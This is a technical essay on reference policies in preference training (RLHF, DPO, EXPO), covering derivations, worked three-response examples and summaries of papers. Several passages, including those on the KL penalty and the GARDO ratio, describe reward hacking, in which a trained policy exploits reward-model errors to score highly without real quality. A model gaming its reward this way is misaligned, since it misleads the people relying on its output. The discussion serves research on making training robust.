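# Reference policies in preference learning: why the ideal one is out of reach and what is used instead

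## How preference training uses a reference policy

A reference policy is a fixed language model that developers use to limit how far another model changes while they train it on human preferences. "Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. For a language model, it means the probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. Preference training adjusts the parameters θ of the trained policy π_θ, and the training objective includes a penalty that grows as π_θ moves away from the reference policy π_ref. Usually π_ref is the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which is the same network after it has learned to imitate example responses but before any preference training.

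Preference training with a reference policy came into wide use with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to human comparisons and then trains the policy to score well on it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used RLHF to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, penalising departures from the pretrained model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that one loss function on preference pairs can replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. DPO still needs a reference policy, but uses it in the loss itself instead of a penalty term. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models whose developers used DPO, alone or in a mixture. He considers DPO a path to a good model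 but doubts that it leads to the best one.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

The training data consist of triples: a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for winning, l for losing). Developers collect comparisons because people are poor at giving absolute scores. Ziegler and colleagues found that their labellers struggled to make consistent fine-grained distinctions with numerical scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. Comparisons are noisy too. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), people chose between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of the pairs they checked, and the hired labellers agreed with the researchers on about 77%.

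Turning such votes into a score takes a statistical model, and the usual choice is the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the chance of a person preferring y_1 to y_2 is

P(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = exp(r(x,y_1)) / [exp(r(x,y_1)) + exp(r(x,y_2))] = σ(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, they are equally likely to be preferred. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the predictions.

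Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The model then predicts that people prefer B to A 73% of the time, C to B 73% of the time, and C to A 88% of the time. In RLHF, developers do not know the rewards, so they estimate them from recorded preferences. They train a reward model to minimise −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), averaged over the pairs, which makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

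### Reward minus a penalty

With a reward model in hand, one could simply train the policy for the highest average reward. RLHF subtracts a second term:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The prompts come from the dataset and the responses from the trained policy, π_θ. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over these responses. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Because the average is over responses from π_θ, the penalty is large when π_θ often gives a response that π_ref almost never gives, but small when π_θ drops a response that π_ref favours. The coefficient β sets how much is subtracted from the reward per unit of KL divergence. In practice, the software spreads the penalty over the tokens (the word fragments that make up the model's text), and the reward usually arrives only at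 the end of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the outputs diverse, so that the policy does not collapse onto a few high-reward answers. Stiennon and colleagues gave much the same reasons in 2020. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic in their style tasks, because labellers judged only style.

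Accuracy matters because a reward model is a learned approximation, and a policy trained against it tends to find its mistakes. In experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, letting the policy move further from its starting point raised the reward but made the text less natural. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tests this more directly by comparing policies trained with and without a KL penalty. The penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model, but the policy did better without it when the reward model had been further trained to be pessimistic, so that it should no longer overrate unfamiliar responses. This fits the idea that the penalty mostly makes up for a reward model's overconfidence.

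The KL penalty does not always stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when these errors are heavy-tailed, so that huge overestimates are not especially rare, some policies can reach any average reward with a KL divergence close to zero and no gain in real quality. Such a policy behaves like the reference nearly all the time but occasionally produces a response that receives far too high a reward. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the penalty is enough. The two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed in most of their tests, but they think independence probably fails in practice.

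Diversity would be a concern even with a perfect reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximizing average reward alone has a degenerate solution, which puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response. In the example, the policy would always answer C. If the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 1, always answering C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61 (using the natural logarithm), for a net score of 0.39. Keeping the reference policy unchanged gives an average reward of 0.70 with no penalty. Some policy between these two scores higher than either.

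### The optimum in closed form

Finding that policy takes a few lines of algebra. Divide the objective by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β.

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), this expression equals the logarithm of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). The denominator is the reference distribution with each response reweighted by its reward. Its values do not add up to 1, so divide them by their sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), and call the result π*. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. The optimum is therefore

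π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Korbak and colleagues interpret this formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior belief and exp(r/β) as the evidence. So if the reference gives a response zero probability, that probability stays zero however high the reward.

With β = 1, the reweighted values for the three responses are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for A, 0.3 × e ≈ 0.815 for B and 0.2 × e² ≈ 1.478 for C. They add up to Z ≈ 2.793, and dividing each by Z gives probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. This policy scores 1.03 on the objective, compared with 0.70 for the reference policy. The table repeats the calculation for a larger and a smaller β.

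| | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 4 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| KL from reference | | 0 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

At β = 4, the optimal policy still gives A the highest probability, although A has the lowest reward, because the reference favours A and the penalty is strong. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives A almost no probability. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the degenerate one that always answers C.

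The ratio of two responses' probabilities under the optimal policy is simpler to compute than the probabilities themselves because Z cancels. For C against A at β = 1, it is the reference ratio times the exponentiated reward difference, (0.2/0.5) × e² ≈ 2.96. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, uses this ratio to explain reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score for poor output. When the reference gives two samples the same probability, their ratio depends only on the reward, so if the reward ranks them in the wrong order, the optimal policy does too.

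### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Computing Z(x) for a real language model would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. DPO avoids the sum by reading the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

A policy and a reference together thus determine a reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Replacing π* with the trained policy π_θ and dropping the constant gives the implicit reward of a response, β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). In the example at β = 1, the optimal policy has implicit rewards of about −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each lowered by log Z ≈ 1.03.

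The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. The term β log Z(x) appears once in the reward of y_w and once in the reward of y_l, with the same value both times because it depends on the prompt alone, so the subtraction removes it. The reference policy does not cancel in the same way, because π_ref(y|x) generally takes different values on the two responses. Collecting terms, the difference is

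β [(log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)) − (log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x))].

The second bracket is the reference margin, which measures how strongly the reference favours the chosen response. For a pair with C chosen and A rejected, it is log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92, which is negative because the reference gives A the higher probability. The margin is zero only if the reference gives both responses the same probability, and losses without a reference model build on this case.

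The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ of this difference, and training minimises its average over the dataset. *LSC-DPO* (2026) writes this loss as −log σ(βm), where the preference margin m is how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference does. The loss depends on the policy only through m. As Lambert notes, training can therefore lower the loss while the probability of the chosen response falls, as long as the probability of the rejected response falls faster.

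In theory, minimising this loss solves the same problem as RLHF, provided that the policy can represent any distribution and the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in a small setting, where a GPT-2 model completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference across 22 training runs with different settings and methods. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL. It outperformed proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward. The experiment tests optimisation when the reward is known, so it does not show how well the implicit reward matches human judgement elsewhere.

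### What each pair contributes to training

Training changes the parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss. For one preference pair the gradient is

−β · w · [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)], with w = σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w).

A step therefore raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The reference policy is frozen and has no gradient, so it doesn't set the direction of the step. It affects the step through the weight w, a number between 0 and 1 that is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues report that leaving out this weight can cause the language model to degenerate.

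Developers normally start training with π_θ as a copy of the reference, so the weights are all equal at first. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes this setup in LLaMA-Factory and TRL, two open-source training libraries that freeze a copy of the initial policy when the user names no reference model. Every implicit reward is then β log 1 = 0, and every pair has weight σ(0) = 0.5, whether the reference ranked its responses well or badly. The loss starts at log 2 ≈ 0.693, the value given in a WalkingLabs tutorial for early training logs. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the average implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses among the logged metrics, so a user can watch the two diverge from zero.

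If β = 1 in the example and comparisons of C with A follow the Bradley–Terry odds, the policy stops changing once it reaches the optimum. The 88% of pairs in which C was chosen then each have weight σ(−2) ≈ 0.12, and the 12% in which A was chosen each have weight 0.88, so their effects on the policy cancel. Real datasets often contain each pair only once. Without comparisons that went the other way, nothing in the loss stops the margin from growing, and the weight shrinks without ever reaching zero. WalkingLabs treats a loss that collapses quickly towards zero as a possible sign that the model is memorising its training pairs.

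The weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference, not on whether it ranks the responses correctly. Suppose training moves the policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). A is still more probable than C, but the ratio of C to A has risen from 0.4 to 0.75, and the weight of a pair with C chosen and A rejected has dropped from 0.5 to 0.35. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies this as a general property of pairs on which the reference favours the rejected response. The gradient begins to fade while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one.

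The preference data cannot correct the choice of reference either. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function has an equivalent implicit reward under any reference that gives every response a positive probability. If the reference in the example is changed to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), with the same rewards and β = 1, the optimum becomes roughly (0.04, 0.17, 0.78). Its implicit rewards are still 0, 1 and 2 up to a constant, so it predicts the same 73%, 73% and 88% and has the same DPO loss on the same comparisons. The original optimum answers C about half the time and the new one nearly four times in five, and this difference comes entirely from π_ref.

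## What an ideal reference policy would be, and why none is available

The preference data cannot settle the choice of reference. "The true reference" or "the ideal reference" can mean three different policies. The data-generating policy is the one that produced the responses in the preference pairs. The target policy is the one developers hope to have when training ends. The trusted policy is one, such as a careful human's, whose every likely response would be acceptable. One policy could fill two of these roles. For example, if a hospital paid its own doctors to write every response in a dataset, the data-generating policy might also be a trusted one. Usually the three differ, and they are hard to obtain for different reasons.

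### The policy that produced the data

The KL penalty is meant to keep the trained policy where the learned reward is accurate, and it works best if the reference policy generated the responses that people compared. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO recipe is to sample two responses per prompt from π_ref, have people label them, and then train against the same π_ref. Developers can follow this recipe exactly if they sample the pairs from their own SFT model. It is harder to follow when they reuse public preference data, which costs far less than collecting new labels.

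The source of the pairs determines which parts of the reward can be learned, because real datasets have only a few comparisons per prompt out of an astronomical number of possible responses. With unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, training would reach the same optimum from any source. This is because the DPO loss for each pair is lowest when σ(βm), where m is one response's preference margin over the other, equals the share of people who prefer that response.

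Two of the three experiments by Rafailov and colleagues already depart from the recipe. For summarisation, they used comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected on samples from one SFT model, but their reference was a different, similarly trained model. Despite the mismatch, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations published by the AI company Anthropic, each ending in two responses from a model described only as a "large (although unknown) language model". Outsiders cannot compute the probabilities of a model they cannot identify, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned a public model, Pythia 2.8B, on the chosen responses. They describe this as a way to reduce the shift from the true reference distribution, which they call "unavailable".

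Naming the sources would not always help. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) trained a translation model on preference pairs from three known sources. Each sentence had a human translation, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA-13B-LoRA, an open translation model with 13 billion parameters. Two automatic scorers rated all three translations. The best became the chosen response, the worst became the rejected one, and the researchers dropped the middle one. In the resulting English-German data, 46% came from ALMA, 37% from GPT-4 and 17% from people. For English-Russian, the shares were 31%, 44% and 25%.

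Before the scoring step, a translation picked at random from the three has the distribution

π_data(y|x) = ⅓ π_human(y|x) + ⅓ π_GPT-4(y|x) + ⅓ π_ALMA(y|x).

Only the ALMA term can be computed. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, so outsiders cannot compute the probability it assigns to an arbitrary translation, and a human translator has no weights to compute one from. The sum must be at least a third of ALMA's probability, but it could be much larger, since GPT-4 or a person might often produce a sentence that ALMA almost never would. The reference margin in the DPO loss depends on the ratio of two such sums, and a lower bound on each barely constrains that ratio.

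Because of the scoring step, whether a translation survives depends on how the other two translations of the same sentence scored, so the mixture weights are no longer one third each and vary from sentence to sentence. Open weights would not be enough either, because a model's output distribution also depends on the instructions around the question and on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. A dataset that contains only prompts and responses includes neither.

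### The policy that training should reach

Xu and colleagues take the reference to be π_w, a policy that exactly matches the distribution of the preferred responses, rather than trying to recover the source of their data. They call π_w "unknown and unattainable" during training and use it only to prove a bound, from which it then drops out.

Nobody has such a policy, and their data illustrate why. The preferred translation comes from whichever source scored highest, and that source changes from sentence to sentence. For translations into English, one of the two scorers rated ALMA's version above the human one 73% of the time and GPT-4's 79% of the time. For translations out of English, the figures were 42% and 49%. To match the preferred data, π_w would have to write like the highest-scoring source for each sentence, which might be GPT-4 for one and a human translator for the next.

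Using π_w in the loss function would also be circular. A language model generates text from the same token probabilities it uses to compute the probability of a response, so anyone who could evaluate π_w(y|x) could also sample from π_w, and would already have the model that training was supposed to produce. The only remaining reason to train would be to copy π_w into a model that is smaller or takes less compute to run, and plain imitation is enough for that.

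Even a developer who had the target policy could not expect the trained policy to stay there if the target were the reference. In the three-response example at β = 1, the optimum was (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). Suppose the developer wants exactly this balance of quality and variety and makes it the reference. The optimum formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e and e² again, and dividing the products by their sum gives about (0.04, 0.16, 0.80), which overshoots the target. The table shows the result of one more round.

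| | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Optimum, used as the next reference | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 |
| Optimum after round two | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 |
| Optimum after round three | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.92 |

Each round adds another r/β to the exponent, so two rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.5 from the original reference. A reference stays the same only if exp(r/β) is equal for every response it can give, meaning that people like all of those responses equally. Any other reference moves towards its best response. The later policies have a higher average reward, and they are better if the reward is accurate and variety has no value. But in that case, (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) was not the developer's target.

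### Losses that cannot leave a good reference alone

The overshoot is not peculiar to DPO. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove a similar result for a broad family of losses, in which the loss on a pair depends on the trained policy only through the quantity

u = μ(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − μ(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

Here μ is any increasing function, and the loss is a function ψ(u) with a single valley. When μ = log, setting ψ(u) = −log σ(βu) gives DPO, and setting ψ(u) = (u − 1/(2β))² gives identity preference optimization (IPO). The family also includes f-DPO, which replaces the KL divergence with other divergences.

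To say that a reference is "already optimal", one needs a standard. Hu and colleagues use the policy π* whose probabilities are proportional to people's preferences:

P(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = π*(y_1|x) / [π*(y_1|x) + π*(y_2|x)].

If 80% of people prefer one response to another, π* gives the first four times as often as the second. Prompts are good if the reference equals π* on them and bad otherwise. The theorem is that if minimising the loss brings the policy closer to π* on the bad prompts, it must also move the policy away from π* on the good ones.

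To prove this, consider a prompt whose data contain one pair of responses, and let p be the share of people who prefer y_1 to y_2. The expected loss on that prompt is pψ(u) + (1 − p)ψ(−u), where u now compares y_1 with y_2. This loss depends on p and u but not on the quality of the reference, so two prompts with the same p have the same best value of u. If the reference is good on one of them and bad on the other, no single value of u suits both, because leaving the good one alone requires u = 0 and correcting the bad one requires u ≠ 0.

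For example, suppose 80% of people prefer y_1 to y_2 on both a good prompt and a bad one. The reference policy gives y_1 and y_2 odds of 4 to 1 on the good prompt, which is optimal, and 1 to 1 on the bad prompt. DPO with β = 1 multiplies both odds by 4. The odds on the bad prompt become 4 to 1, which is optimal, but the odds on the good prompt become 16 to 1, so the policy gives y_1 about 94% of the time instead of 80%.

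The formal theorem has four assumptions:

- Every prompt is either good or bad.
- The data contain only one pair of responses for each prompt.
- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.
- At least one good prompt and one bad prompt have the same preference probability p.

Hu and colleagues think that one could relax the restriction to a single pair. The earlier version of their theorem, in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024), does not require equal p, and it is false without that requirement. If people are evenly divided on the only good prompt, DPO's best u there is zero, so DPO leaves the reference unchanged on that prompt while it corrects a bad prompt on which people divide 80 to 20. This exception is narrow for DPO because its best u, (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)), is zero only at p = 0.5. DPO therefore changes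 an optimal reference wherever people have any preference.

This is a defect only if π* is a good ideal. Suppose 90% of people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. Then π* gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time, and a loss that raises the odds of a correct answer from 9:1 to 81:1 has arguably improved the model. Hu and colleagues defend π* with a case in which people like two responses almost equally and strongly dislike a third. A policy that maximises reward would drop one of the two good responses, while π* keeps both. Their argument is persuasive for open-ended requests, where variety is useful, but much weaker for questions with one right answer.

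The theorem also describes the exact minimum of the loss, which real training seldom reaches. Hu and colleagues point out that when each pair has only one label, the observed p is 1 and the exact minimum of the DPO loss does not depend on the reference. They attribute the reference's influence in practice to early stopping and similar limits on training.

Their remedy, called EXPO (explicit preference optimization), gives up the implicit reward and comes in two versions. The compositional version adds two terms:

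average of log(1 + π_θ(y_l|x)/π_θ(y_w|x)) over the preference pairs, plus λ × average of −log π_θ(y|x) over responses sampled from π_ref.

The preference term is smallest at π*, and the sampling term is smallest at the reference. On good prompts these are the same policy, so the reference minimizes the whole loss for any weight λ. On bad prompts the two policies differ, and λ sets the compromise between them. Hu and colleagues had proposed the same loss in 2024 under the name TYPO.

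The regression version penalises the squared gap between the trained policy's preference probability for the chosen response, π_θ(y_w|x)/[π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x)], and a weighted average of the reference policy's preference probability and the true share of people who prefer that response. That share is unknown, but Hu and colleagues prove that replacing it with 1 for each recorded choice leaves the minimum unchanged.

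Preservation was tested on a toy problem with two prompts and three possible responses to each. On the good prompt, the reference and π* were both (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). On the bad prompt, π* was (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and the reference was (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Over a wide range of λ, EXPO preserved the reference's distribution on the good prompt and improved it on the bad one. DPO, IPO and f-DPO drifted further from π* on the good prompt as the penalty weight shrank. At β = 1, DPO's closed-form optimum on the good prompt is about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). On the bad prompt, people like the first and third responses equally, so DPO keeps the reference's incorrect 3 to 1 ratio between them at every β.

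The evidence from real data is weaker. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each loss and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. After a correction for answer length, the model trained with the regression loss won 20.3% of comparisons and the one trained with DPO won 16.7%. Without the correction, both won 14.6%. These figures measure overall quality, so they do not show whether training preserved what the reference already did well.

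### A policy that one could trust

A developer might want a careful person's way of answering as the reference because the KL penalty would then be large for responses that person would almost never give. This choice avoids the circularity of using the target policy. The person may be slow, expensive or merely competent, so the developer may still want to train a model that does better while staying within the range of what the person might do. But computing the penalty requires π_ref(y|x), the probability that the person would give response y to prompt x, and a person provides only responses.

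Usually there is only one response per prompt. FLORES-200, the dataset on which Xu and colleagues based their experiments, has one human translation of each sentence. A single translation doesn't show how often the same translator would have chosen another wording. It may also be poor. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the human translator of a Chinese sentence about Haiti's electoral council left the abbreviation "CEP" unexplained, while GPT-4 spelled out the name.

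More samples help less than one might expect. If a response does not appear among n independent answers from the same person, its probability is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. This limit is 95% for n = 1 and still about 3% for n = 100. The true probability could be 3% or one in a billion, and the difference matters because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability. For example, if β = 1 and the reward model scores this response 10 and every other response 0, the optimal policy gives the response more than 99% of the time when the person's probability is 3%, but only about twice in 100,000 answers when it is one in a billion.

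Counting samples cannot give usable probabilities for text of ordinary length. If each token of a fifty-token answer had a probability of one half given the tokens before it, the whole answer would have a probability of about one in 10¹⁵. The person would almost certainly never write it again, even though it was a typical answer. A developer therefore has to fit a model to the samples and use the model's probabilities. For responses the person did not write, those probabilities depend on how the model generalises from other text, so the reference becomes a guess about the person, and its largest relative errors are likely to be on unusual responses.

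The sampling term in the compositional version of EXPO needs only samples from the reference, which a human or a closed model could supply. But it measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction from RLHF. This divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), is large when the trained policy drops something the reference does and small when the trained policy adds something new. Suppose a trained policy copies the trusted person half the time and otherwise gives a response that the person would never give. The KL divergence in this direction is log 2 ≈ 0.69, but in the direction that RLHF uses, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), it is infinite.

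## What an imperfect reference does to the trained model

None of the three ideal references is available, so developers train against a substitute, and the trained policy inherits some of the substitute's faults. If the substitute is slightly wrong about every response, one can calculate a limit on the damage. The damage can be much greater if the substitute omits some responses or gives a little probability to things a careful person would never do.

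### Errors in the reference carry over to the optimum

Let p be the ideal reference, in any of its three meanings, and let q be the substitute. Suppose that log(q(y|x)/p(y|x)) lies between −ε and ε for every response y, and that the reward r and the penalty weight β are the same in both cases. Then the optimal policy under q differs from the optimal policy under p by at most 2ε in log-ratio on every response. The proof starts from the closed form of the optimum, π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, and takes three lines:

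- Dividing one optimum by the other cancels exp(r/β), which leaves log(π*_q/π*_p) = log(q/p) − log(Z_q/Z_p).
- Each term of the sum Z_q is between e^(−ε) and e^ε times the matching term of Z_p, so log(Z_q/Z_p) also lies between −ε and ε.
- The right-hand side is the difference between two numbers in that range, so it lies between −2ε and 2ε.

The result does not depend on β. In the three-response example, p is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Suppose a developer replaces p with a uniform reference, which gives each response a probability of one third. The largest error is on C, where log(0.333/0.2) ≈ 0.51, so the bound is 1.02. The table compares the two optimal policies.

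| | β = 4 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum with reference (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.41, 0.32, 0.27) | (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) | (0.04, 0.16, 0.80) |
| Optimum with uniform reference | (0.25, 0.33, 0.42) | (0.09, 0.24, 0.67) | (0.02, 0.12, 0.87) |
| Odds of C against A, original reference | 0.66 | 2.96 | 21.8 |
| Odds of C against A, uniform reference | 1.65 | 7.39 | 54.6 |
| Largest log-ratio between the optima | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

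The uniform reference makes the odds of C against A 2.5 times too high at every β. Lowering β makes this error matter less for typical answers, since both policies then answer C nearly always. But the relative error on unlikely responses grows, and if one of them is dangerous, its exact probability may matter more than the common answers.

The bound also limits how much the substitution lowers the policy's score on the original objective. A policy's score falls short of the best possible score by β times its KL divergence from the optimum, so the shortfall is at most 2βε. In the example at β = 1, the policy trained against the uniform reference scores 0.98 instead of 1.03.

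The bound's weak point is that the log-ratio must stay within ε for every response, and errors add up across tokens. If two models' next-token log-probabilities never differ by more than 0.01, their log-probabilities for a 200-token answer can still differ by 2. The bound then allows the optimal probabilities to differ by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. If the substitute gives some response zero probability and the ideal reference does not, ε is infinite and there is no bound.

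The proof compares optimal policies, and a real model may not reach either of them. Korbak and colleagues note that there may be no setting of the model's parameters that produces the optimal distribution, in which case training can only look for the nearest distribution the model can produce. The proof also holds the reward fixed, but the reward that DPO learns from limited data depends on where the responses came from.

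### How the reference combines with the preference data

What DPO learns from a given dataset is the subject of a theorem by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They write π_w(y|x) for the distribution of the chosen responses and π_l(y|x) for that of the rejected ones, and assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these distributions. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

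π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x)]^(1/β).

The sign ∝ means the probabilities still need dividing by their sum. Pan and colleagues prove the result by setting a derivative of the loss to zero, but a short argument about pairs gives the same answer. If the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, y_1 is chosen and y_2 rejected with frequency π_w(y_1)π_l(y_2), and the reverse happens with frequency π_w(y_2)π_l(y_1). The odds that y_1 wins are therefore the ratio π_w/π_l at y_1 divided by the same ratio at y_2. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy predicts these odds, so the implicit reward of a response is log(π_w/π_l), up to a constant for each prompt.

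The argument does not use the Bradley–Terry model, so the formula holds even if no hidden reward explains people's choices. The formula also implies that DPO favors anything more common among the chosen responses than the rejected ones, whatever the reason. Suppose a developer takes every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected response from a weak one, without asking anyone to compare them. The strong model opens 40% of its answers with a greeting and the weak one 10%, and users do not care either way. The chosen-to-rejected ratio is 4 for answers with a greeting and about 0.67 for answers without one, so at β = 1 training multiplies the odds of a greeting by 6. Training on users' true rewards would leave the odds unchanged.

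If the reference in this example is the weak model, the trained policy greets 40% of the time, as the strong model does. Pan and colleagues point out that, in general, when β = 1 and the rejected responses are drawn from the reference, π_w, the distribution of chosen responses, minimises the DPO loss. For DPO to reproduce that distribution, the reference must therefore be π_l, the source of the rejected responses, rather than the source of the data as a whole. Any error in a substitute for π_l carries over to the trained policy, which becomes π_w multiplied by the ratio of the substitute to π_l and rescaled.

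Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits how well DPO can perform. This follows from the formula only near β = 1, and they report that developers often choose β between 0.03 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the exponent 1/β is 10, and the odds of a greeting grow by a factor of about 60 million. The exact minimum of the loss is then a model that differs from the weak model in the same ways the strong model does, but far more. Training normally stops well before reaching that minimum.

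The independence assumption fails for the standard recipe, in which people compare two responses from the same source. A chosen response has, on average, been compared with a weaker one, so the chosen and rejected responses are related. Suppose the developer draws both responses from the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and people choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model. Counting each response's wins and losses and putting the ratios into the formula at β = 1 gives about (0.21, 0.30, 0.49). The true minimiser of the DPO loss on those data is still the reward-maximising optimum, (0.18, 0.29, 0.53). The formula understates the differences between responses because it uses each one's average record and ignores which responses it was compared with.

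When the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from π_w and π_l, DPO agrees with the reward-maximising solution only if π_w/π_l is proportional to exp(r). There is no reason to expect this in datasets that label responses by their source.

Pan and colleagues also tested how much each response in a pair matters in practice. They started from one SFT model with 8 billion parameters, had a reward model rank five responses to each prompt, and trained on different pairings. On prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, they kept the rejected response at the worst level and raised the chosen one from low to best. The model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the chosen response at the best level and varied the rejected one, the score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. These results fit the formula's emphasis on π_w but do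 not test the formula, because the experiment varied measured quality and not the two densities.

### Responses the reference leaves out

Both results so far require coverage, meaning that the reference and the data give some probability to every response that matters. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO needs a strong form of coverage and that a weaker form is enough for RLHF. The paper assumes that the reference generated the preference data, so a response that the reference omits never appears in a comparison. The strong form, global coverage, means that no policy gives any response more than C times the probability that the reference gives it. The reference must therefore give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C.

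Their counterexample has three responses, A, B and C. The reference gives A and B a probability of one half each and never gives C. With rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B, and β = 1, the optimal policy is about (0.27, 0.73, 0). Multiplying the probabilities of A and B by e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 and giving the remainder to C produces a policy of about (0.24, 0.66, 0.10). Its implicit reward is off by only 0.1 on every response the reference can produce, so the average squared error is 0.01. But it answers C about a tenth of the time and the reference never does, so its KL divergence from the reference is infinite. Its value, which is average reward minus β times the KL divergence, is therefore minus infinity.

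Song and colleagues deliberately set a stricter condition than DPO does, requiring the policy's implicit rewards to be nearly right in absolute terms. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two implicit rewards, which is the same for this policy as for the optimum. Even a policy of roughly (0.03, 0.07, 0.90), with the ratio of B to A held at e, would fit all the comparisons perfectly while answering C nine times in ten.

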